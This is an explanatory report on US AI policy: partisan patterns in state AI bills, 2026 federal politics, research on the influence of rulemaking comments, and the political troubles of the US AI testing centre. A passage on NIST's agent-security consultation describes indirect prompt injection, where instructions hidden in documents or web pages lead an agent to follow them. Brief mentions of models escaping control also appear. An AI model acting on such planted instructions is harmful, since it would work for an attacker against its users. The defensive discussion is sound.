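Between 2019 and 2022, state legislators considered about 150 AI bills, and some attracted strong support from both parties. Jacobson and colleagues wanted to know why AI caused so little partisan conflict at first, and what might end the cooperation. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to all 7,355 state legislators and received 129 responses from 44 states. They also studied the votes, testimony and speeches behind four of the five laws regulating AI that they found states had enacted in those years.

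The survey showed agreement on general questions. About 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed about how to regulate it, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. They also disagreed about particular uses. For example, 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police AI outweighed its benefits.

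The four laws suggest what turns general agreement into a party dispute:

- **Idaho, 2019.** A Republican proposed a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free from bias, and opponents denied that racial bias was a problem. Supporters dropped the requirement and asked only for public access to information about how the software worked. The legislature passed the bill unanimously.
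- **Illinois, 2019 and 2021.** Both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race and ethnicity, although it contained no penalties.
- **Colorado, 2021.** Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported a bill on discrimination in AI-based insurance pricing, and ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes. No academics testified. The vote followed party lines.
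- **Colorado, 2022.** Six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition in schools and policing, and only two witnesses testified against it. Some Republicans who had strongly opposed the insurance bill voted for this one.

Jacobson and colleagues use these cases to identify four possible triggers of partisan conflict: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who takes part, and which policy area the issue belongs to. They use the term "subsystem shopping" for presenting an issue as part of the policy area where it will face the least resistance. For example, Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, so the debate wasn't only about crime.

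Some business interests supported regulation. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail payments, helped draft the Idaho bill. These companies lose customers when courts release more defendants without bail. An advocate looking for Republican support might therefore start with an industry that AI threatens.

Some of the evidence is weak. Only about 2% of legislators answered the survey, and Republicans made up 65% of respondents but 54% of all state legislators. The two Colorado bills differed in many ways, so the academics' testimony may not explain the difference in votes. The researchers also studied only bills that became law, which leaves out any that failed because of partisan conflict.

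Even so, supporters of the Idaho bill chose to give up its test for bias, which some of them had considered the point of the bill. That concession let them win every vote. Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on weak rules can hide a deeper dispute. Republicans may accept a notification rule because it costs businesses little, while Democrats may see it as a first step towards stronger rules. The researchers think cooperation is becoming harder as AI companies organise their lobbying and legislators move on to stronger rules.

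### Where the parties stand in late 2026

Voters are still less divided than politicians. In October 2026, Navigator Research found that 66% of Americans wanted more AI regulation, including 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. But few people choose a candidate over AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of respondents named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote.

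Republican leaders mostly oppose strict rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium in September and proposed a summit with the companies, but Senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk". Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for models that escape control (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The administration has also shifted its position since Trump attacked AI's critics. In October, its new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks, including loss of control over models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

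Democrats agree that AI is urgent but not on what to do about it. One party insider told Irwin and colleagues, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Other Democrats would start by extending California's and New York's disclosure rules nationwide, and another group wants independent audits.

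Some proposals still have support from both parties. Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have worked on a bill that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan put forward the FRONTIER Act.

Forecasts about a federal law changed after the election. In September, Basu thought agreement on one was almost unimaginable, probably until early 2029, whichever party won Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first months of 2027. One reason is that Democrats, with 56 Senate seats, would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Four Republicans would not be enough to override a veto.

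The Democrats' advantage on AI could also make cooperation harder. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* (2026) finds that the party has a significant lead among voters on the issue. If AI becomes known as a Democratic issue, Republicans may oppose even proposals their own voters like.

### The case for ordinary policy methods

AI as Normal Technology argues that "tech is not exceptional", and that governments able to handle health or nuclear policy can handle AI too. Politicians don't need to be experts, because they can rely on experts on their staff and in agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The essay admits that there aren't enough of these experts. It also accepts that policy is slow, but blames partisan gridlock and constitutional checks, which delay every kind of legislation.

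On this view, lawmakers don't have to keep pace with the technology, because they regulate its effects on people. The FTC has used its existing powers against companies that made deceptive claims about AI. If an employer's software discriminates, officials can enforce discrimination law. Some new threats will need new laws, but according to the essay, this should be relatively rare. In a later guide, AI as Normal Technology adds that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so society has many chances to intervene between the two.

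Dickinson makes a stronger version of the argument. New technologies from the printing press to social media have provoked wonder, then fear, then hasty laws. Dickinson argues that lawmakers can't know enough to write good rules for a changing technology, and that large companies tend to shape the rules in their own favour. Courts can apply general laws on fraud, injury and contracts to new cases. Dickinson wants changes to the law to be rare, modest and general.

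Recent lawsuits support part of this argument. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. They followed the approach of an earlier case against Meta and relied on consumer protection law, as Hashim and Irwin report, so no legislature had to pass an AI law first.

Existing law works less well for the most serious risks, because courts usually act after someone has been harmed and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. The argument about deployment is also weaker for models that companies use internally. Anthropic's AI, for example, is speeding up the company's own research, where there may be no customer to deceive or job applicant to reject. California's SB 53 deals with this by requiring large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally.

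The essay cites Biden's executive order on AI as proof of how much the government can do without new legislation, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Two of the newsletter's writers now combine the argument with a more dramatic view of AI. Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they still expect people and organisations to change more slowly, and think this will determine how quickly AI has an effect. For example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but companies will still have to test them in clinical trials that take years. They don't regard existing institutions as fixed, so they want to know how to make those trials faster and more efficient.

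Researchers also disagree about how close AI is to taking over AI research. In one group's tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. METR estimated faster progress, but on well-specified tasks, so the two findings are compatible. If AI learns to do open-ended research too, companies could develop AI with dangerous abilities before slower institutions have time to respond.

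### Which differences hold up?

Disagreement about the size of the risks is the best candidate for a difference in kind between AI policy and other policy areas. Regulators of drugs and nuclear reactors also face uncertainty, but they can usually agree on what evidence would reduce it. In AI, people disagree about that too, including whether good results on today's models are any evidence about future ones.

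AI's speed, company-held evidence and use in every sector are differences of degree, because all three have close parallels in other policy areas. Legislators could reduce the evidence problem by requiring disclosure, as they did for medicines. Use across sectors makes advocacy more expensive, but governments already divide responsibility for chemicals among many authorities. Speed could become a difference of kind if AI begins to train its own successors, which drugs and reactors cannot do.

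Having a few leading companies and being the subject of rivalry between states do not set AI apart from other policy areas. Banking is also concentrated, and the nuclear rivalry was more dangerous. Many voters still find the argument about rivalry with China persuasive, so advocates need an answer to it.

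## Do public comments change what agencies decide?

Public comments sometimes change US regulations. Requests to clarify wording succeed more often than requests to change policy, and older research found that businesses had more influence than other commenters. The effect of comments on AI policy is less clear. Agencies mostly consult the public about AI through requests for information (RFIs), and they have to do very little with the replies. Researchers also know much more about what people send to agencies than about what officials do with it.

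### How an agency makes a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) and later court decisions set the usual steps:

1. **Proposal.** The agency publishes a draft rule. Courts also expect it to disclose the scientific data it relied on.
2. **Comments.** Anyone can send written "data, views, or arguments", often for 30 or 60 days. Most agencies collect them on a public website, Regulations.gov.
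3. **Consideration.** The agency must consider the relevant material it receives and respond to significant comments.
4. **Final rule.** The agency publishes the binding text with a statement explaining its basis and purpose.
5. **Court review.** People affected by the rule can sue, and a judge can overturn it if the agency acted arbitrarily, for example by ignoring an important objection.

The APA doesn't mention a duty to respond. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains that courts first treated an unanswered objection as a sign of poor reasoning. In a 1977 case about fish products, for example, an appeals court criticised an agency for leaving "vital questions" from commenters unanswered. In 2015 the Supreme Court described responding as a required step in the procedure.

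This duty gives commenters some power, because an agency that overlooks a serious point risks losing in court. But an agency can reject every suggestion it receives if it gives adequate reasons. It can also answer similar comments together.

Courts also limit how much an agency can change between the proposal and the final rule. A memo from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) describes the "logical outgrowth" doctrine, which is meant to leave agencies room to respond to comments while giving people adequate notice of what the final rule might cover. If a commenter persuades officials to adopt a completely new idea, the agency may have to publish a new proposal and ask for comments again. Advocates who want a different kind of rule therefore have good reason to approach the agency before it publishes a proposal.

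Some rules skip the comment stage. *No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026) describes how governments on both sides of the Atlantic have recently reduced opportunities to comment. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to repeal rules without taking comments if the rules conflicted with recent Supreme Court decisions. The Department of Health and Human Services had already stopped seeking comments on rules that the APA exempts, including those on research grants.

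The European Commission normally consults the public at several stages, including a 12-week consultation while it prepares a major proposal. In 2025 it skipped that consultation for some fast-tracked packages of laws. It held meetings with selected stakeholders for some of these packages, and most attendees came from organised interest groups.

### Why an RFI carries weaker duties

A request for information (RFI) contains questions instead of proposed text, because an agency usually issues one before it has drafted anything. The Administrative Procedure Act's duties to consider and respond to comments apply to rulemaking, so an agency can read the replies to an RFI and publish nothing. If it later issues voluntary guidance, someone whose evidence it ignored will usually have no binding rule to challenge in court.

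RFIs are common in AI policy partly because much of the work falls to NIST, which writes guidance and has no general power to regulate AI developers. One advantage for outsiders is that officials may not yet have chosen an approach, and a commenter can suggest something new without running into the logical outgrowth doctrine. But commenters have to guess which options officials are considering, which makes it harder to send them something they can use.

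### How often agencies change the text

In *Sweet-Talking the Fourth Branch* (2006), the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee analysed 1,444 interest group comments on 40 federal rules and found that they often changed the content of the rules. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and found that only business commenters influenced the final rules. Business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

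These results give AI safety groups reason to be cautious about relying on comments. But businesses may sometimes have asked for changes that officials already wanted to make, which would make their comments look more influential than they were. The rules are also more than 20 years old, and none dealt with today's AI.

More recent work finds that agencies often discuss comments without acting on them. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy. A mention in the agency's explanation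 therefore doesn't by itself show that an advocacy group succeeded.

The kind of change a comment requests also matters. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, studied comments on prominent regulations and found that requests to clarify the language led to changes more than half the time, while requests to change the substance succeeded much less often. Agencies wrote long replies to objections about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy because of them.

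The largest study comparing draft rules with final rules is *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), which collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies over ten years. It used AI models to match the points in comments to particular provisions. When an agency modified a provision, it adopted wording from about 11% of the matched comments in the final rule and acted on another 12% in its own words. For provisions the agency added, the figures were 26% and 32%.

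These percentages leave out provisions that the agency kept as they were, so they don't give the chance that an average comment will succeed. Similar wording also doesn't prove that the comment caused the change. People checked 70 of the AI's labels, and where the AI had found that an agency adopted a commenter's language, they agreed 80% of the time.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, also looked at provisions that nobody commented on. They broke proposed rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into 12,243 obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest.

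Much of this gap may exist because some rules attract many comments and also change a lot. Within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for heavily discussed obligations, but the plausible range ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the comments may have made no difference. Commenters addressed only 5.6% of the obligations, and most of the EPA's revisions were to obligations that nobody had mentioned. Legal deadlines, lawsuits, White House review or the agency's second thoughts could explain such changes.

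Fan and Yao also found that the EPA revised obligations that commenters supported and those they opposed at similar rates. This suggests that officials don't treat comments as votes. The researchers counted wording changes as revisions too, so their figures can't show how often commenters won a change that mattered to them.

### What officials respond to

Tran and colleagues surveyed 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. They were describing their own behaviour, and officials may prefer to remember being persuaded by evidence. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, gives their account some support. Between 2010 and 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, responded more to higher-quality comments from members of Congress, but no more to comments from powerful members such as committee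 chairs. However, Kinnard measured responses by citations in the final rules, and Love's results show that a citation often leads to no change.

The Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy* describes research by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies changed rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different types of organisation. A safety group might therefore gain more by signing a joint comment with a hospital association or an insurer than with another safety group.

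Large numbers of similar comments seem to achieve little by themselves. According to Tran and colleagues, a 2022 study by Balla and three co-authors found that mass comments had little measurable influence on final rules. The most extreme case in Spangher and colleagues' data is the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. The proposal attracted about 25 million comments, many from organised campaigns, and the commission went ahead with the repeal.

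Campaigns like this may still be useful as outside advocacy, because they can show elected officials that voters care about an issue and help an organisation find supporters. Balla and Bunea also argue that mass comments let people express their values in a process that experts otherwise dominate. But an organisation that wants to change a technical definition will probably do better with one detailed comment.

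### What people send to agencies about AI

Tran and colleagues give the most detailed account of comments on AI. They found 40 federal consultations that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. These consultations received 13,698 comments. The researchers removed submissions shorter than two pages (most of which came from individuals), near-identical letters, and some other files. They then used AI to extract and classify the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

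The comments didn't fit the pattern that researchers call information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. The table shows how many sources each type of commenter cited compared with a business comment of the same length, where 1 means the same number.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2* |
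| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Difference from business could be due to chance.*

Trade associations often represent the companies that cited so little. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies write informally and their associations make the legal case.

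Citing one's own work was common in every group. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% did so at least once, and businesses did not differ reliably from the other groups. Just 38 organisations produced more than half of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

Preprints, research papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, made up 41.9% of the citations to research. Commenters of all types cited them at similar rates after the researchers accounted for differences between organisations. Relying on preprints is reasonable in a field where journals can take longer to publish a paper than developers take to release a new model, but it leaves agency staff with more to check. Preprints made up 64.1% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities, although the business figure comes from only 117 citations.

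Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options available to officials, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow it. The citation counts can't support such a strong distinction, because a group can cite 50 papers that all favour its position, while a company can cite nothing and still report unpublished test results that may be the most useful information the agency receives. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine how commenters used their citations.

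### Why evidence isn't the same as influence

Tran and colleagues could not measure influence because many of the consultations have not led to a regulation. Even a well-supported comment can fail because officials already know the research, lack the legal power to act on it, or work for an administration that wants something else. Levin cites the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg, who argues that officials have their own goals and pay most attention to industry and other experienced participants.

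Organisations can also lobby the White House Office of Management and Budget while it reviews important rules before agencies publish them. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes to them. A company could therefore submit a short comment with few sources and, by lobbying, still have more influence than a university that submitted a long one.

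A comment that changes nothing in the current document may still give a court a reason to overturn a rule, or give officials material to use if they return to the subject later. Studies that compare one draft with one final text will miss both effects.

### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what to include in a national AI Action Plan. It received more than 10,000 comments, and the White House published the plan that July.

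The leading developers got some of what they asked for. Anthropic had asked the government to test AI models for national security risks, strengthen controls on chip exports and make it easier to supply data centres with power. The plan included measures on all three, and assigned the testing to CAISI, as the Commerce Department's AI centre was then called. OpenAI had asked for federal protection from state AI laws. The plan included a weaker measure, which directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding.

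OpenAI had also asked the government to protect developers' freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Many artists and writers opposed this. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical letters, from an animation artist and a small business owner, objecting to the "special carve outs in copyright law" that OpenAI and Google wanted. The plan didn't address copyright, possibly because of the opposition, but the White House could also have preferred to leave the question to the courts, which were already hearing several cases about it.

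It is just as difficult to tell whether the developers' comments led to the parts of the plan they liked. Trump had ordered the plan in January 2025, before anyone commented, as part of an effort to remove barriers to AI development. Companies that asked for less regulation were recommending what the administration already intended to do. To measure the comments' influence, researchers would need to know what officials had planned to write before reading them.

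### Securing AI agents

NIST's request for information on the security of AI agents is a narrower case. Agents are AI systems that can take actions such as sending emails or running code. NIST received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, summarises them. Most of the organisations it lists are companies or trade associations, but it also lists California's privacy regulator and researchers from Princeton and MIT.

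Almost all the commenters wanted NIST to extend its existing security frameworks instead of creating a new one. Many considered indirect prompt injection the most serious threat. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a document or web page, and an agent that reads it may follow them. Several argued that developers can't rely on the model to refuse, so they also need a control outside the model that blocks forbidden actions.

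Commenters competed more over how to identify agents. Many wanted each agent to have its own verifiable credentials, much as an employee has a login, and several promoted their own technology as the basis for this. Trade associations wanted any guidance to be voluntary. Only one commenter, a group representing app developers, warned that guidance designed around the largest companies could shut out small ones.

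Wallsten and Lam think one company would have difficulty controlling the result, because the commenters sell many different parts of an agent system. They are more worried that NIST will make one company's design the default for everyone else. Courts could use a voluntary standard to judge whether a company was negligent, and insurers and government buyers could require it. A comment on voluntary guidance can therefore affect companies that never agreed to follow it.

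If NIST does extend its existing frameworks, the comments may not be the reason, because NIST had already listed those frameworks in its RFI and asked whether they needed additions for agents. An unusual request, such as the one on behalf of small developers, would be a better test of influence, because there would be fewer other explanations if it appeared in the guidance.

### Comments written by AI

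AI makes comments much easier to write. Spangher and colleagues tested what would happen if people relied on it. They asked several models to comment on proposals in 558 past rulemakings and compared the results with the comments people had sent. The models imitated the style of real comments fairly well, but only 18–30% of their points matched one that a person had made.

The models' comments were also less critical than people's. Only 5.1% of GPT-5 mini's points opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of people's, and its points drew on personal experience much less often. Most models' comments agreed more with those of government or industry than with those of labour unions, and instructing the models to write from a particular group's perspective didn't correct this. GPT-5, the newest model tested, came out in 2025, so current models may do better, but no model has information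 about what happened in a particular hospital or factory unless somebody provides it.

The study didn't test how officials react to AI-written comments. At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse the comments they receive. This may make it easier to group similar submissions and find unusual ones, but agencies could miss a valuable point if the software classifies it as a minor variation on a common argument.

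AI may be more useful to advocates for reading a proposal than for writing comments on it. Fan and Yao suggest that civil society groups could use AI to find the deadlines, exemptions and reporting duties that affect the people they represent. This would help small organisations that can't pay a lawyer to read hundreds of pages.

### What a useful comment contains

Suppose an agency proposes that companies operating AI agents must report serious incidents "within 30 days of discovery". An association of hospitals might write:

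> Section 4(b) does not define "discovery". In 11 of the 14 incidents in our attached log, a hospital reported the problem before the operator's engineers confirmed it, with a median gap of nine days. An operator could start counting from either date. We suggest replacing "discovery" with "the first report of the incident to the operator, from any source". Operators would need a monitored address for reports, which we estimate would cost about $2,000 a year. Our log covers only hospitals, so the gap may differ elsewhere. If the agency prefers to count from the engineers' confirmation, we ask it to say so and explain why.

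This invented comment identifies one provision and suggests wording that an official could copy into the rule. It also provides data that the agency probably doesn't have, and states the limits of that data. The final request makes it harder for the agency to reply in general terms. Because the suggestion stays close to the proposal, the agency could probably adopt it without starting again.

A comment like this may also be one of only a few. Spangher and colleagues found that half of the provisions that received any comments received no more than two. An organisation with good evidence about an obscure clause might be the only one to write about it. In reply to an RFI, the association would have no clause to correct, so it would need to explain why the agency should require incident reports at all and suggest a first draft of the requirement.

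## Can advocates build a strong and independent AI agency?

Advocates can help an AI agency gain money, staff and legal authority, but they can't make a government listen to it. In April 2026 the White House removed the new director of CAISI, the US centre that tests AI models, after four days in the job. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Like CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute can't compel companies to do anything, but it has a much larger budget and appears to have more influence.

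Most research on agency independence is about regulators that come to serve an industry. CAISSI's troubles in 2026 came mainly from politicians, so the usual protections against industry would have done little to prevent them.

### What advocates can change

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and in 2026 the centre also had about $5 million from a loan by the federal Technology Modernization Fund. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how lawmakers tried to increase this funding. A draft bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. Lawmakers also wanted more money in the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's $20 million ceiling. Advocates who want a bigger agency therefore have to persuade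 the people who write the budget, who may have little interest in AI.

In mid-2026 CAISSI also had no statutory mandate for its main tasks, such as testing foreign models and managing voluntary agreements with American developers, and neither the government nor the companies had to act on its findings. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write these tasks into law. That would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but officials could still ignore its advice. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that, with the bill's extra money, the centre could do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

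The Great American AI Act would give the centre new authority to license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would have to use a licensed auditor but could reject the auditor's recommendations.

Some lawmakers have also considered moving the centre to another department. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Department of Energy has experience with national security work. It also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so a move there might give the testers better equipment.

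Hiring rules affect how well an agency can compete with AI companies for specialists and how easily a government can shrink it. In February 2025 the Trump administration targeted the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, in its mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). New agencies are especially exposed to such firings because many of their staff are recent hires.

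Germany is still designing an AI security institute, so advocates there can influence the design before the government settles it. LawAI lists the institute's mandate, financial flexibility and location as open questions, and suggests that the government could set it up as a state-owned limited company. Such a company can often hire and set pay more freely than a ministry can.

Advocates can also ask for a law that requires the centre to publish its evaluations. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", which left the decision to officials. The law could instead require a public report by a fixed date, with an exception for details that would help an attacker.

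### Do fellowships change policy?

Outsiders can supply an agency with staff as well as lobby for it to get more. A fellowship typically pays for a specialist to work in a government office for a year or two, while a secondment lends the government another organization's employee. For example, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets US agencies borrow people from universities and some non-profits. Fellowships and secondments can both bring in expertise long before Congress raises an agency's budget.

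There is little good evidence about what AI policy fellowships achieve. An organisation can count the fellows it has placed and the jobs they took afterwards, but people who apply already want to work in AI policy, and many might have found a way in without help. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. It would also have to look at what their offices did, since fellows can have successful careers without changing policy.

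For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024. A former congressional staffer told them that extra technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Depending on the case, this could be because better-informed staff drop an unworkable idea, or because they have brought their funder's assumptions with them.

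Companies pay for some of these posts. Another interviewee said that some government roles have no public funding, or need a third party to pay for them, and that companies can help "fill the gap". Foundations fund posts too. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and agencies, has received much of its money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Critics object that such funders buy influence over which AI risks lawmakers worry about.

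A funder can have this influence without giving anyone instructions. The former staffer said that companies can support academics who sincerely agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. The same could happen when a foundation selects fellows. Publishing who pays each fellow would let colleagues take this into account, but it wouldn't widen the range of people selected. Having several funders with different views would do more. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of the news site Transformer, which discloses this in its article on strengthening CAISSI.

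### SeedAI's three years with DARPA

An outside group can also try to start a new programme inside an existing agency. Austin Carson, who founded the Washington non-profit SeedAI, describes one attempt in *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government*. He wanted the military to study what could go wrong when several language models interact while helping people make decisions under attack from an adversary.

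Carson tried to add a few lines to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The first version gave the task to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research. Representative Ro Khanna supported it and it almost passed, but it annoyed DARPA. Carson learned that the agency's staff wanted to choose their own subjects and disliked working on anything others had already tried. The next year, lawmakers still found the idea confusing.

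By the third year, the Senate was holding forums on AI and more people were thinking about AI agents. SeedAI redirected the text to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and it passed. The law required a report, which gave officials months to think before they had to act. Carson later learned that DARPA had started a programme on the subject anyway, and he attributes much of this to the three years of pressure.

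The account comes only from Carson, who had a reason to see the campaign as a success. DARPA's researchers could have become interested in AI agents for the same reasons as everyone else, and Carson says nobody told SeedAI what the agency was doing. The story is better evidence about tactics than about the campaign's effect on DARPA. Carson picked a narrow question and a bill that was almost certain to pass, but gave DARPA instructions before finding out how it reacted to them.

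### The British and American institutes

The UK and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023. The two agreed to share research and test models together, but they have developed differently.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute and announced a new name in February 2025 | The Commerce Department founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, at President Biden's direction |
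| Legal position | Part of the UK's science ministry, with no direct regulatory powers | Part of NIST, with no regulatory powers and, in mid-2026, no statute listing its tasks |
| Yearly budget | About $80–90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 |
| Staff | More than three times as many as CAISSI | A small team with a strong technical reputation |
| Access to models | Companies cooperate voluntarily | Companies cooperate voluntarily |

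The British budget figure is an estimate based on two comparisons, which imply similar totals. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer also counts the loan and finds that the UK institute has almost six times as much as CAISI.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' reports on the models listed several vulnerabilities found through the UK institute's testing and none found by CAISSI. The reports may understate CAISSI's work, because companies choose what to include and CAISSI may have passed on findings that nobody published.

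British officials also seem to listen to their institute more. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ as interim director. These connections may explain as much of its influence as its funding does, and a comparison of two countries can't separate the two effects.

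The UK institute, however, often keeps its test results private, along with whether companies acted on them, for reasons of security and intellectual property, according to reporting cited in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025). British voters may therefore learn about a government test mainly from the company whose model was tested. Yew and Judge also say AI companies have given the institute money.

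### What happened to CAISSI in 2026

The Trump administration had already changed the centre's purpose. When it renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that others had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre would still evaluate AI systems, but it would also promote American innovation.

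In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher, became CAISI's director and lost the job four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, a company the administration disliked. Chris Fall replaced him. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI.

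On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, rather than the centre, to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. The same month, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

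The centre also had little say in that month's biggest decision about AI, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was one of them. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that he didn't directly oversee AI testing but was Amazon's point of contact when the company raised concerns about Anthropic's safety.

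Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials on 26 June, asking them to let the centre publish again. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports had warned businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He supported the NSA's involvement but wanted the two agencies to work together.

Fall resigned on 20 July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the centre's acting director. Despite the halt to publication, the British and American institutes released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, later that month. They found that its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting cyberattacks.

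On 13 August Ro Khanna, who had supported SeedAI's amendment, asked Lutnick to explain the loss of both directors, the deleted web page and the blocked reports. Khanna (2026) also asked whether the centre would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, as the administration's own plan required. Republicans and Democrats had both argued that an open testing centre helps the country compete with China.

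In late September an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, and the centre became CAISSI. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Budd had written to these officials, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to help run the centre about six months earlier.

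According to ABC News, the White House had asked CAISI officials by 8 November to report informally to one of its offices. The centre still had no permanent director and had not resumed its reports on models. It still publishes some work, such as the draft guidance on "uplift".

### Lost independence or better access?

Critics fear that political appointees will now influence decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the centre will soften or withhold findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that such institutions need nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. An informal arrangement worsens this concern, because without a document setting out the chain of command, Congress can't easily find out who approved or blocked a report.

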